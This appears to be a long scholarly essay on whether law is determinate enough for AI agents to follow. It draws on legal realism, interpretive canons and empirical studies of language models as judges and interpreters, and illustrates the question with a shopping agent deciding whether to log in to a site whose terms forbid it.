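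Decision-makers still had to choose which precedent applied, and they gave no reasons for their choices. The most similar past case sometimes had the wrong outcome, and a wider search usually found another with the right one, so there were precedents for both results.

### Twenty-eight pairs of canons

Karl Llewellyn thought lawyers were in that position all the time. In Llewellyn (1950), *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision and the Rules or Canons*, he reports finding 26 different ways that one good state court had handled its own precedents in a single day's opinions. He considered all of them correct. He thought it was a mistake to suppose that cases and the rules for reading them yield one right answer to a disputed question, when the correct answers available are "two, three, or ten".

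For statutes he printed a list, compiled largely by Charles Driscoll, that pairs 28 canons with 28 replies, labelled with the fencing terms "thrust" and "parry". The first thrust is "A statute cannot go beyond its text", and its parry is "To effect its purpose a statute may be implemented beyond its text." Another thrust is "Every word and clause must be given effect". Its parry is that words put in by mistake, or at odds with the rest of the statute, "may be rejected as surplusage". Justice Barrett followed this canon when she relied on the word "so" in *Van Buren*. A lawyer who thought the drafters had added "so" without much reflection could answer with the parry.

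If opposing canons are as evenly matched as they look, they cannot settle a dispute, because each side has one to cite. Llewellyn concluded that a lawyer has to sell a reading "by means other than the use of the canon", above all by showing that it makes sense of the situation. He did not think this made courts erratic. He estimated that in about six appeals out of ten, judges feel the sense of the case so clearly that arranging the authorities is almost automatic.

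The experiment by He and colleagues avoids this problem by giving each model one canon at a time. Surplus Meaning, Negative Implication and the instruction to follow grammar resemble thrusts on Llewellyn's list, but the models never received the matching parries. Readers unsurprisingly agree more when they have only one side of the argument.

A realist would want to know whether different canons produce agreement on different answers. If they do, whoever picks the canon decides the case. The data suggest this but do not prove it. Both Narrow and Broad clearly reduced disagreement on two of the five rules in the table, those about humanity's benefit and assumptions. The same two instructions often reversed the verdicts that models had given without a canon. But the averages do not show whether the panel agreed on yes under one canon and no under the other for the same conversation. Counting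 such conversations would answer the question.

The redrafting experiment is more direct evidence, because it used a single judge model. For each of the five rules, the researchers found at least 40 conversations with an entropy of 0.9 or more, which means that at least four of the 12 interpretations led to each verdict. The rule, conversation and model were the same, so the choice of canon determined the verdict. These conversations were unusual, and on many other rules, such as a ban on giving specific medical advice, the canon made almost no difference. This fits the narrower realist claim that method leaves judges a choice in marginal cases and much less of one elsewhere.

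Michael Sinclair, a law professor, thinks Llewellyn's list is less damaging than it looks. *Only a Sith Thinks Like That* (Sinclair 2006) goes through the first seven pairs of canons and the cases cited for them. He argues that each canon presupposes certain conditions, so two canons that seem to contradict each other may apply in different circumstances. In the case behind "A statute cannot go beyond its text", two West Virginia statutes might have overlapped, and the court presumed that the legislature had not meant one to encroach on the other. A court can presume this and still read a statute generously where it would not encroach on another.

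This is a fair criticism of a list that gives 56 maxims and almost no context, and it weakens the charge that a lawyer can always find a canon for either side. But Sinclair regards canons only as aids to discovering what the legislature intended, and they give way to clear evidence of that intent. They will therefore help an agent least when the evidence of intent is disputed.

Canons do not seem to constrain Supreme Court justices much either. In *Dueling Canons*, Krishnakumar (2016) studied how often justices on opposite sides of a case rely on the same interpretive tool. Precedent, another of the survey's partial solutions, led to more such duels than most traditional canons did. She also found no sign that canons could make justices vote against their ideology. The Supreme Court mostly hears hard cases, so canons may well constrain judges more in ordinary ones.

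### Whether agreement shows correctness

Agreement among interpreters can add evidence that they are right, but only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five judges has a 70% chance of finding the correct answer and they make their mistakes independently. A majority will then be right about 84% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

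The models in He and colleagues' panel probably share many mistakes. Four of the five come from two families, and all five tended to read rules broadly when given no instructions. As the researchers note, leaving the canon unspecified is not neutral. A unanimous verdict may reflect this shared tendency more than the meaning of the rule.

The calculation also assumes that a correct answer exists. Where the legal sources support two outcomes, five models can converge on the same one because of how developers trained them, but their agreement is not evidence that the law requires that outcome.

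### A published method

Someone who favours canons can accept all this and still defend them as conventions, like the rule about which side of the road to drive on, where either side will do as long as people know which. A developer could choose a method of interpretation, publish it and build its agents to follow it. Customers and businesses could then foresee how the agents would read an unclear law and plan accordingly. The developer would at least have to choose the method in public and before knowing whom it would favour, even if, as a critic may say, this only moves the judgment from the case to the choice of method.

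Lawyers make a similar argument about judges. Mendelson, who studied how the Supreme Court used canons under Chief Justice John Roberts, describes the view that canons make interpretation predictable and give Congress a stable background for writing laws. Some scholars go further and want every judge to adopt a fixed doctrine, or Congress to enact rules of interpretation. Sinclair opposes such plans because a canon applied where its conditions do not hold will produce a bad reading.

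AI agents are in some ways better suited than judges to a fixed method. A developer can give every copy of a model the same instructions, and outsiders can test the model on thousands of invented cases before relying on it. Disagreement between models from different companies would matter less than disagreement between judges, as long as people know which model they are dealing with.

The method would have to be quite detailed, however. "Follow the plain meaning" would not have decided *Van Buren*, because both sides claimed to be doing that. *Textualism in Practice* (Krishnakumar, 2024) suggests that textualism may contain contradictory commitments, for instance to legal stability and to fair notice of what the law requires, so judges who apply it faithfully can still diverge. The experiment with chatbot rules also suggests that a developer would need different canons for different laws.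 If the developer simply chose the canons that produced the most agreement, it could end up with the legal equivalent of the safety song.

A published method would make a practical difference for the agent at the login page. Suppose its developer adopts the canon against reading into a statute what its text does not cover. The hacking statute does not mention terms of use, so the agent logs in. Under a purposive method that gave priority to an owner's control over its computers, the agent would stay out. A shop that knew the developer had chosen the canon could put up a technical barrier to automated visitors, which would bar the agent under either reading of the statute.

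Precedent gives the agent less guidance. On a strict reading, *Van Buren* settled only that bad motives do not make access unauthorized. On a loose reading, the majority's worry about criminalizing employees who break computer policies extends to customers who ignore terms of use, so the agent may go ahead.

Redrafting would be the surest remedy. The developer could add an instruction never to log in where a site's terms forbid automated access, and the agent would then behave predictably. But it would be following the developer's rule rather than the law, and might refuse errands that the law permits. If the developer kept the canon instead and the agent logged in, the shop could still sue, and the developer's choice of canon would not bind the court.

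## Learned legal judgment

Like James Kent, an experienced lawyer has a feel for how a case should come out before she looks for authorities. She seldom interprets a statute by picking a canon and applying it. The remaining answer to the realists is that an AI system could acquire the same feel from training, without anyone having to write it down.

The realists supply the best argument for this answer. In Leiter's view, judges decide cases in regular ways because they share training and experience. These are not rules, but they leave traces in opinions, briefs, contracts and textbooks, and a language model learns from far more text than any lawyer could read. If lawyers' agreement never came mainly from rules, a model that learns from legal practice might reach the agreement that rules alone cannot produce.

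### Standards that nobody has defined

Models already learn some standards that nobody has defined for them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that nobody has to define "helpful" in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a basic method of training chatbots. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text. People compare pairs of its answers and pick the better one, for example the more helpful. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the first.

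Something similar seems to happen with legal argument. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, graded a large contract law exam and months later ran the same papers through ChatGPT. He reports in the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* that the two sets of grades had a very high correlation, although he had given the model little guidance. He has since joined professors from other law schools in a more systematic study.

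A model's success at grading law exams is evidence that it can learn a lawyer's unwritten standards, because few professors could write down everything that separates a good answer from a mediocre one. But exam questions are often open on purpose, and two students who reach opposite conclusions can both earn top marks. A model that grades well can recognise a good argument for either side. Llewellyn assumed that competent lawyers could do this too, and he thought they still had to choose between the arguments.

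### Training data as precedent

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* offers a theory of how a model might make that choice. Caputo compares a language model to a judge, who looks for a pattern in statutes and earlier decisions and extends it to the case in front of her. If several extensions fit the earlier decisions equally well, she chooses between them on grounds such as justice or policy. A model likewise extends patterns in its training data to a new prompt. Where several responses are plausible, alignment training makes some more likely, much as principles of justice or policy guide the judge's choice.

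Much of this comes from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined an ideal judge called Hercules. Hercules begins with several possible readings of the law and discards any that do not fit most of the important past decisions or that state no principle of justice. From the rest, he picks the reading that shows the community's law in the best light, judged by political morality. Caputo compares the test of fit to a model's initial training on text, and the choice among the remaining readings to the later training that aligns the model. The comparison is loose, because Hercules applies moral principles even when he tests for fit, while a model in its initial training learns the patterns in its data, good or bad.

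The theory also draws on H.L.A. Hart, and on Cass Sunstein, who thinks lawyers mostly reason by analogy between cases. Holmes appears only in passing, and Llewellyn, Frank and Cohen do not appear.

Their absence matters because Dworkin held that even hard cases have a right answer in principle, which good interpretation can find. A developer who thinks of a model as a small Hercules may assume this too. But Caputo also quotes Dworkin's concession that a real judge relies on "a fairly individualized working conception of law", so that judgment becomes more a matter of feel or instinct than of analysis, as Kent could have said of his own judging.

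The test of fit would have done little to decide *Van Buren*, because the narrow and broad readings of the hacking statute both had precedents and respectable defenders. The decision would have fallen to the second step, where Hercules would have to defend his choice as a matter of political morality. A model's choice would depend on which reading its training had made more likely, and its developer might never have thought about the statute.

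Caputo comes close to the realists when he complains that neither Dworkin nor Sunstein can explain how to get past judges' after-the-fact rationalisations. He hopes AI will help, partly because a model is not pursuing a political outcome and partly because researchers may learn to inspect its internal workings. The second reason is stronger, because a model trained on judicial opinions learns from any rationalisations they contain. It can therefore reproduce the results of judges' political motives without having such motives itself.

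### Teaching a model which facts matter

Sunstein acknowledges that any two cases have countless similarities and differences, so a lawyer reasoning from past cases needs some theory of which similarities count. In 2001 he argued that the AI of the time could not reason as lawyers do because it had no such theory.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes an attempt by University of Washington researchers to teach AI systems legal judgment through examples. The researchers collected legal questions from a Reddit advice forum and existing case studies, and drafted several possible AI responses to each. One question concerned a legal strategy for a mobile game company, and the responses ranged from a refusal to specific advice. Legal experts discussed which response they preferred and what would change their minds, such as learning that many of the players were children.

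The researchers turned these remarks into a list of features that matter, including the user's location and whether vulnerable people were involved. A language model then wrote new versions of each case that varied these features, for example by changing only a person's age. Members of the public judged how an AI system should respond to each version. The resulting collection shows which changes in the facts led people to change their answers, which court opinions rarely show so clearly.

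Researchers could use this method on the case of the shopping agent at the login page. In one version, the shop might warn the customer about automated visitors, and in another it might ignore such visitors for years. The answers would show which facts people think important. But the method can test only the features that somebody thought to vary, and Caputo objects that experts alone choose them. It also records what experts or the public think an agent should do, which may differ from what the hacking statute requires. When Caputo described the project, the researchers had not yet used it to train a model.

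### One principle or many

A developer who trusts a model's judgment can write fewer rules. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* recounts a 2023 test of this idea, in which Anthropic researchers compared models trained on a fairly detailed constitution with models trained on a single principle, roughly that an AI should do what is good for humanity. The single principle worked well despite its vagueness, and the model trained on it detected harmful content better than one trained on human feedback. Detailed principles, however, gave the researchers more control over particular kinds of behaviour.

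The short version leaves the AI system to decide what "good for humanity" means, which the researchers saw as a potentially huge problem. They expected its interpretation to be "culture-bound" and to depend in some complex way on the text it had learned from. "Follow the law" is a similar instruction. It may work very well for most requests, but where the law is unclear, the system's interpretation depends on its training data.

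Anthropic's original constitution also borrowed directly from law. It drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the company's researchers considered one of the most representative sources of human values they could find, and on Apple's terms of service. These texts were sources of values for the model to learn, much as statutes are for Nay. They didn't specify which country's law the model should obey or what it should do when lawyers disagree about that law.

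Caputo calls such models majoritarian because the view that dominates their training data tends to dominate their output. Suppose 70% of a model's training text on the hacking statute favours the narrow reading, so the model gives that reading a probability of 70%. Developers usually add some randomness to a model's choice of words. If the agent simply drew its answer according to these odds, it would log in to about 700,000 sites out of a million and refuse to log in to the other 300,000, even though the facts were identical. If its developer removed the randomness, it would log in every time. The second policy is more consistent, but it rests on the same evidence about the law.

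### A model in the judge's seat

Several researchers have compared models' legal conclusions with those of judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, with an experiment that other scholars had run on 31 US federal judges. The judges had decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Versions of the case differed in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

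Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had taken part in the original experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. According to Tech.co's *Study*, a trade-press report, the students followed precedent 85% of the time and GPT-4o more than 90%. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a human judge, but none worked.

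The comparison includes only 31 human judges, about eight for each of the four versions of the case, so two or three unusual judges could change the result. Posner now describes the effect of sympathy on the judges as marginal.

He reported a further experiment in a lecture in April 2026, which the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises. The problem was choice of law, in which a court must decide whose law applies to a dispute connected to more than one jurisdiction. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors. The AI models applied the governing rules consistently and made no errors.

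A perfect score needs careful interpretation because the researchers counted any departure from the law as an error. That is fair when the law is a rule, but when it is a standard, a judge who reaches an unexpected result may be using the discretion the standard gives her, as Posner and Saran accept. Some of the judges' inconsistency may therefore have been lawful.

These experiments support the realists' claim that judges respond to the facts of a case as well as to the rules. They are much weaker evidence about underdetermination, because testing whether someone follows precedent requires a case in which precedent points one way. GPT-4o behaved like a formalist in such a case, but that does not show what it would have done with two respectable precedents that pointed in opposite directions.

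The resemblance to students is some evidence against the theory that models learn practical judgment. Students have read the rules and the opinions but have not spent years in court, and the realists thought that experience shapes much of how judges decide. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in the lecture. If GPT-4o had absorbed the profession's unwritten habits from its training data, it should have resembled the judges more closely. Later training may have suppressed those habits, but the experiment cannot show whether this happened or whether the model never absorbed them.

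### The average judge

Judges have more discretion in sentencing than in most decisions, and models do well at it by one measure. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that models proposed with the average sentence that judges gave. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence and treat the average as a minimal standard.

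This result is useful to anyone worried about defendants who receive harsh sentences because they drew a harsh judge. But the measure favours any system that avoids extremes. Suppose five judges would give a defendant two years and five would give six. Each judge is two years away from the average of four, while a model that proposes four years matches the average exactly, even though none of the ten judges thought four years was the proper sentence.

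A compromise of this kind may be sensible for a prison term, but an agent at a login page cannot average the judges' answers. If seven would let it in and five would not, it still has to either enter the site or stay out.

### Following doctrine and predicting courts

O'Keefe and colleagues are attracted to the idea that an agent should do what it predicts a court would allow. Posner and Saran's results point to a difficulty with this idea. If a model applies doctrine strictly, it will mispredict the cases in which judges do not.

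Suppose precedent favours shops in disputes over automated access, but judges side with the customer in six cases out of ten when the customer is elderly or disabled and relies on an AI agent to shop. A model that strictly follows precedent would predict a win for the shop in every such case and be right four times out of ten. A model that had learned how judges behave would predict a win for the customer and be right six times out of ten. It would also let the agent into the site for a sympathetic customer but not for an unsympathetic one, even if the site's terms of use were the same for both.

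Posner thinks models are strict because they learn from judges' published opinions. These give the formal reasons for decisions, which he calls the "official story" of law, and leave out judges' other motives and the pressures on them. The University of Chicago Law School's summary of the lecture describes the paradox that a model may reproduce the rhetoric of judging faithfully but miss how judges decide. The realists said the same of law students who read only the opinions in their casebooks.

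Large collections of outcomes reveal some of what the official story omits. In *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, Mahari and Lera (2024) assembled 112,312 civil lawsuits from US federal trial courts. They show that courts assigned the cases to judges at random. Otherwise, a judge's results might merely reflect the kind of cases she received. They found that a judge's biography and the pattern of cases she had cited early in her career both helped predict her decisions.

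A model trained on such data could learn things that appear in no opinion, as Stiglitz's model of the Supreme Court did. AI systems can therefore learn to predict courts, but this requires different training data from learning to reason as judges do in their opinions. Felix Cohen's two questions, how courts decide and how they ought to decide, each need their own training set. A developer who wants a model to have "good legal judgment" still has to choose between them.

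Strictness is often preferable in a law-following agent. A principal who wants something illegal will usually have a moving explanation, and an agent that gives no weight to sympathy is harder to persuade. The advantage is clear in O'Keefe and colleagues' vignettes about extortion and political murder. It is less clear for a standard such as "reasonable care", which must be applied in light of the particular facts. The judgment that the model was supposed to learn includes telling relevant facts from those that merely arouse sympathy.

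### One question in nine forms

Judgment also has to be stable. In an insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping", the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom consulted AI models about the word's ordinary meaning. He reasoned that because models are trained on an enormous range of writing, from great novels to comment threads, they may reflect how ordinary people use words. The court decided the case on other grounds.

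Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, tested this idea on 138 imaginary insurance claims. In one, a driver's policy covers car accessories, and a minor accident damages his satellite navigation system. Each model had to say whether the policy, as ordinary English speakers would understand it, covered the loss. The researchers worded every question in nine ways, keeping the facts and the policy the same. Some versions reversed the order of "yes" and "no", some asked whether the driver was *not* covered, and others asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement.

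The 15 models and 138 claims made 2,070 combinations. The model gave the same verdict in all nine forms in only nine of these combinations. If each verdict had been a coin toss, about eight combinations would have been unanimous, since the chance of nine tosses matching is 1 in 256.

That comparison understates the consistency of GPT-4, the best model in the group, because a model can misread one awkward form, such as a question about whether it disagrees that somebody is not covered, without being confused about insurance. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in at least eight of the nine forms for 68 of the 138 claims, compared with about five expected from coin tosses. Some smaller models hardly seemed to respond to the facts. When asked the plain yes-or-no question, one version of Llama, Meta's family of open models, found every loss covered, and another found none covered.

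The researchers also had answers from an earlier study of 1,338 American native speakers of English. In 84 of the claims, a majority thought the policy covered the loss. The models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with the respondents' answers, and the correlation varied a lot with the model and the form of the question.

Earlier work supports this. Two law professors, Hoffman and Arbel, tested models on five contract scenarios with 20 paraphrases of each prompt, and were optimistic about using AI to interpret contracts. Choi (2025) expanded the test to 2,000 paraphrases per scenario. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he found that the answers were unreliable and that the pattern differed between models, training methods and ways of reading a model's output.

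All these results come from models that were already old by late 2026. None of the 15 models in the insurance study was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and the researchers mainly measured the first word of each response. A current model would probably handle the double negatives easily. The figure of nine in 2,070 may not hold for today's agents, but the test is easy to repeat on them.

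One of the doubts Purushothama and colleagues raise applies to newer models as well as older ones. They suspect that a model asked about a word's ordinary meaning relies more on what people have written about words, in dictionaries and language forums, than on how people use them. Posner's complaint about the official story of judging points to a similar problem, because a model learns a great deal about judging from what judges say about it, and they may not actually decide cases that way.

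A developer could ask the model in one prompt whether the law permits the agent at the login page to enter, and in another whether the law forbids it. If the two answers conflict, either the model is unreliable or the legal question is so close that the wording of the prompt decides the answer. To find out which, the developer could put the same two questions to experienced lawyers. If their answers were consistent and the model's were not, the problem would be in the model.

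### Choosing a model

Two stable models can still disagree, for example about what a contract is. On Holmes's prediction theory, a contract is something like an option to perform or pay damages. Others regard it as a promise that a person ought to keep. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, John Rizner, a product manager at the legal software company Filevine, says that a company or court that picks an AI tool is, at scale, picking between such philosophies.

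He recommends that lawyers disclose which models and prompts they use, and check important advice against several systems. Parties who expect an AI to help settle their disputes could also name a "model of record" in the contract. This is a sensible way to get determinacy in the sense of settlement, and the parties at least agree to it in advance. The shop and the customer in the login example have made no such agreement. The customer, or more likely the agent's developer, chooses the model, and the shop has to accept that model's interpretation of the law.

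### Cases without a true outcome

A model needs a record of outcomes to learn what courts do, and for many disputes no such record can exist. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, call this label indeterminacy. A label is the outcome attached to a training example, such as "breach" or "no breach". It is indeterminate when someone's intervention has made it impossible to know what the outcome would otherwise have been.

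If a court denies a defendant bail, nobody can find out whether he would have returned for his hearing. A model trained to assume he would have fled learns to copy the court's decision to detain him rather than to predict what he would have done. Similarly, when the parties to a lawsuit settle, nobody learns what the judge would have decided. When the losing side does not appeal, the record contains the trial court's decision but not the one a higher court would have made.

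Leaving out the doubtful cases does not solve the problem, because parties do not settle or appeal at random. A company may pay to settle the claims it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win. A model trained only on the cases that reached judgment would then learn that companies usually win.

Label indeterminacy can occur without the underdetermination that concerned the realists, and vice versa. The justices in *Van Buren* disagreed about the law, but the case has a clear label. When a company settles a hopeless claim for a small sum to avoid legal fees, the claim has no label, even if every lawyer involved knows what the law says. A researcher who finds that a model predicts badly therefore has to ask whether the law left the answer open, the labels were wrong, or the model was weak.

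Steging and Zbiegień tested how much the treatment of doubtful labels matters, using judgments of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. A Chamber of seven judges hears most cases. A few go on to the Grand Chamber, whose 17 judges make the final decision and sometimes disagree with the Chamber. The researchers wanted to model the Grand Chamber, so they treated the true label of each Chamber case as unknown. They had 5,902 Chamber cases and only 191 from the Grand Chamber. As in Nay's experiment, the facts came from the court's own account, written after it had ruled.

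They trained the same kind of language model with nine methods of filling in the missing labels. The table shows how each method would treat a Chamber case in which six judges found a violation and one did not. The scores measure how well the models predicted later Grand Chamber decisions, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Treatment of Chamber cases | Label for a 6–1 finding of violation | Score |
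|---|---|---|
| Accept the Chamber's decision | Violation | −5 |
| Copy the most similar Grand Chamber case | Whatever that case decided | 5 |
| Enter each judge's vote separately | Six violations and one non-violation, each with a seventh of the weight | −6 |
| Average the votes | 0.86 of a violation | 2 |
| Find a violation if any judge did | Violation | 1 |
| Find no violation if any judge dissented | No violation | 4 |
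| Keep only unanimous decisions | Left out | 1 |
| Use Grand Chamber cases only | Left out | 19 |
| Use Grand Chamber cases only, giving more weight to those that resemble Chamber cases | Left out | 23 |

None of these models predicted well. The test set contained just 34 Grand Chamber cases, and scores varied widely between training runs, so the ranking is not very reliable. Still, treating the lower court's decision as the truth, which is the usual practice in this field, did no better here than guessing what the higher court would do.

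The effect on individual cases was more striking. For one ordinary Chamber case, the models that counted any single vote as a violation gave an average prediction of 0.93, close to certainty that the Court would find a violation. The models trained only on unanimous decisions gave 0.02 for the same case. The researchers found nothing in the facts that clearly explained the difference. The models were weak, and a better one might vary less, but each of the nine treatments rests on an assumption that nobody can check.

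A lawyer who forms a view of how courts behave also learns from cases that settled, and she too has to guess how a court would have ruled. But she usually knows that she is guessing, and she may remember why the parties settled. Once a developer labels training data with a guess, the model learns from it as it would from any other outcome. Most disputes between online shops and AI shopping agents will probably end when the shop blocks the agent or the parties reach a private deal. If a developer labels the blocked cases as violations and the deals as permitted access, the next agent will learn a rule about terms of use that no court has adopted.

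## Whether the answers assume what the realists denied

A developer who labels a blocked shopping agent as a violation makes a legal judgment, perhaps without noticing. Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, argue that people make similar judgments whenever they ask AI to interpret unclear law. Their "law of conservation of judgment" holds that value judgments removed from one stage of interpretation reappear at another, such as the choice of model, the wording of the prompt or the method that the prompt prescribes. If they are right, the five answers may move the choice that the realists found in judging without removing it.

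Coan and Surden, like most critics of AI in legal interpretation, write about AI systems that help or replace judges. An agent that only has to stay within the law has a different task, and some of the criticism does not apply to it.

### Judgment that moves

Coan and Surden illustrated their argument by asking two leading models of 2024, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to act as Supreme Court justices in two cases. The cases concerned whether states may ban abortion before a fetus can survive outside the womb and whether universities may consider race in admissions. Each model received four prompts for each case. One named no method of interpretation, one specified the approach of the liberal justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, and two specified originalism, which here meant reading the Constitution as the public understood it at its adoption. The short originalist prompt only named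 the method. The long one added that the original meaning is often indeterminate and counts as settled only if at least 75% of the public at the time would have recognised it.

The two models' answers matched on every prompt. On abortion, they struck down the bans when the prompt named no method or asked for the liberal one. They upheld the bans under the short originalist prompt but struck them down under the long one. The person writing the prompt could therefore decide the case by choosing how much originalist theory to include.

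Coan and Surden then put standard counterarguments to both models, which reversed themselves every time. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the published example lists arguments for only one side and tells the model to "rewrite your decision", which invites a reversal. The exercise was also very small, as Coan and Surden acknowledge.

Even when a prompt doesn't specify an interpretive method, the answer depends on one. The Third Amendment forbids the government to quarter soldiers in a private house in peacetime without the owner's consent. In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2024) asked ChatGPT and Claude whether it would also stop a state governor from moving into somebody's home. ChatGPT's answer was no, because a governor is not a soldier, while Claude's was yes, because the amendment protects homes from the government more generally. Someone who consulted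 only one of them would have seen a confident answer and no sign that it depended on a choice between text and purpose.

Coan and Surden describe a spectrum with constitutional disputes of this kind at one end and age limits and filing deadlines at the other, where wording, precedent and the prospect of an appeal leave a judge little room. They think AI might help courts resolve easy cases and separate them from hard ones. Most of a shopping agent's work is at the easy end, where there is little judgment to conserve. But their argument applies in full at the login page. If the developer does not choose between the two readings of the hacking statute, the agent's training will determine which one it follows.

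The comparison with physics is only rough, as Coan and Surden say. Moving a judgment can also improve it, for example when a developer publishes the method of interpretation all its agents will use.

### Consistent answers and correct ones

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) examine proposals for judges to ask language models what legal texts mean, or even have them write whole decisions. They find that these proposals have to close two gaps. One, the reliability gap, is that small changes in the model, prompt or software can change the answer. They asked an older OpenAI model the question from the trampoline case, whether installing a trampoline counts as landscaping, 1,000 times in formal English and 1,000 times in casual, badly punctuated English. In the formal version, 12% of the answers were yes and 8% were no. In the casual version, 7% were yes and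 42% were no. The remaining answers were indefinite.

The epistemic gap is that a perfectly consistent method may measure the wrong thing. A large, careful survey of cereal buyers could establish what they believe about the temperature of the sun, but not the temperature itself. Grimmelmann and colleagues consider four reasons to think that language models measure legal meaning, and reject them all.

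One reason is that the models have learned from an enormous amount of ordinary writing. But exposure to text does not by itself prove that a model understands it, so people have to test what the model does with the text.

The next reason is testing, which requires a benchmark. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude the briefs in 37 Supreme Court cases, and it decided 27 the way the Court had. In the other ten, Unikowsky was often more persuaded by Claude than by the Court. Grimmelmann and colleagues point out that he can't then use the Court's decisions to measure accuracy. Anyone who thinks the model judges better than the Court needs an independent standard of good judging.

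Persuasiveness cannot be that standard. A well-argued opinion used to be decent evidence that its author had worked through the problem, but a language model can write one without doing so. Predictability is not enough either, since a rule that always favoured the party with the longer name would be perfectly predictable but arbitrary.

Much of this criticism is about what makes a court's decision legitimate. Grimmelmann and colleagues compare a judge with a mathematician. A valid proof is still a proof even if it came to the mathematician in a dream. But a judge who lets a pet octopus choose the winner and then writes an excellent opinion has not judged the case properly, because the parties were entitled to a decision that someone had reasoned out in good faith.

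This objection applies to agents that exercise public power, but not to the shopping agent. It doesn't matter why a driver stays below the speed limit, and a shopping agent that obeys the law does so even if its method is inscrutable. But a person whose devices an AI investigator has searched may reasonably want to know how the investigator decided that the warrant covered them.

The two gaps matter for both kinds of agent. An agent whose interpretation of the law changes with the punctuation in a customer's message is not following the law in any useful sense. The epistemic gap is harder to close, because a developer needs some account of what the law requires to test whether an agent complies. Grimmelmann and colleagues think that researchers could validate models for routine matters, such as finding common but invalid clauses in rental agreements, where there are many similar examples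 to test them on. The realists also had the least doubt about the law in such matters. They worried about marginal cases, for which a developer has no agreed answers to use in testing.

Grimmelmann and colleagues also doubt that parties gain much by agreeing in advance on a model and a prompt for settling their disputes. The outcome may depend on so many details that the parties might as well negotiate the dispute they expect directly. In the login case, the shop and the developer could agree on whether shopping agents may enter.

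### The hypothetical reader

Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, are willing to assume that language models could closely imitate how the public understands words, but they deny that this would give judges objective evidence of what a law means.

Pruss and Allen mainly target the textualist claim that a law's ordinary meaning is a fact that judges can discover. Textualists usually ask how a hypothetical reasonable reader would have understood the text, and Justice Barrett described ordinary meaning as "a construct" in a 2017 article. Pruss and Allen call ordinary meaning a "normative phantom" because deciding what a reasonable reader would take into account is partly a value judgment.

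*Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) is one of their examples. A 1964 statute forbids employers to discriminate because of sex, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether this protects gay and transgender employees. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that it does, because an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men objects to something it would accept in a woman. Justice Samuel Alito, a textualist like Gorsuch, replied in dissent that hardly anyone in 1964 would have read the words that way. A perfect simulation of public opinion in 1964 would have supported Alito's description of it, but the two justices disagreed about whether that opinion was relevant, which the simulation could not have settled.

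Pruss and Allen make a similar point about a study by Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams. Engel and McAdams tried several prompts on an OpenAI model and preferred one whose answers came close to those in an earlier survey of 2,800 people about what counts as a vehicle. Pruss and Allen argue that this reconstructed the survey and discovered nothing about the law. They add that deciding cases by even a flawless poll would lack democratic legitimacy, because it would replace a judge's prejudices with the crowd's.

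An agent that only has to comply with the law can do so without an objective account of meaning, as long as it knows how officials will apply the law. But it still has to decide which context matters. If an online shop has ignored automated visitors for years, someone reading its terms of use could treat that as permission or as irrelevant, and no amount of data about how people use words will settle which reading is right.

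### Four strengths of determinacy

The critics show how easily people mistake evidence of one kind of determinacy for evidence of another. If a model gives the same answer thirty times, for example, a developer may take this as proof that the law has one right answer, when it is only evidence that the model's answers agree. The critics do not show that an AI agent is unable to keep within the law.

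Law can be determinate in four ways: a question has one right answer, competent readers agree on the answer, a court or similar body settles it, or there are reliable odds on what that body will decide. The first is the strongest, and it is the only one that the realists as a group rejected, mainly for litigated cases. They accepted that competent readers mostly agree about routine matters, but denied that the rules alone produce this agreement.

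An agent needs reliable odds, meaning odds that are calibrated and also respond to the facts in front of it. Statisticians call a forecaster calibrated if events that she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster who gave each of Stiglitz's Supreme Court test cases the same 73% chance of reversal would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts would not have distinguished one case from another.

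| Answer | What it needs | Why | What the realists thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standards | Agreement | A model can learn a standard from past cases only if similar cases came out alike | Accepted this where decisions follow the facts, as in Oliphant's cases |
| Duty to obey | One right answer | The agent has to sort every action into legal or illegal | Denied it for most litigated cases, but not for plain crimes |
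| Courts | Settlement, and reliable odds until a court rules | The agent usually acts first | Accepted settlement; most hoped for odds, but Frank doubted them |
| Interpretive method | One right answer if developers use the method to find what the law requires; agreement if they publish it as a convention | Readers who share a convention can foresee the result without thinking it correct | Denied that canons give one right answer; had no quarrel with conventions |
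| Learned judgment | Agreement if the model imitates lawyers; reliable odds if it predicts courts | Training can reproduce only the regularities in the data | Accepted that shared training and experience make judges' decisions regular |

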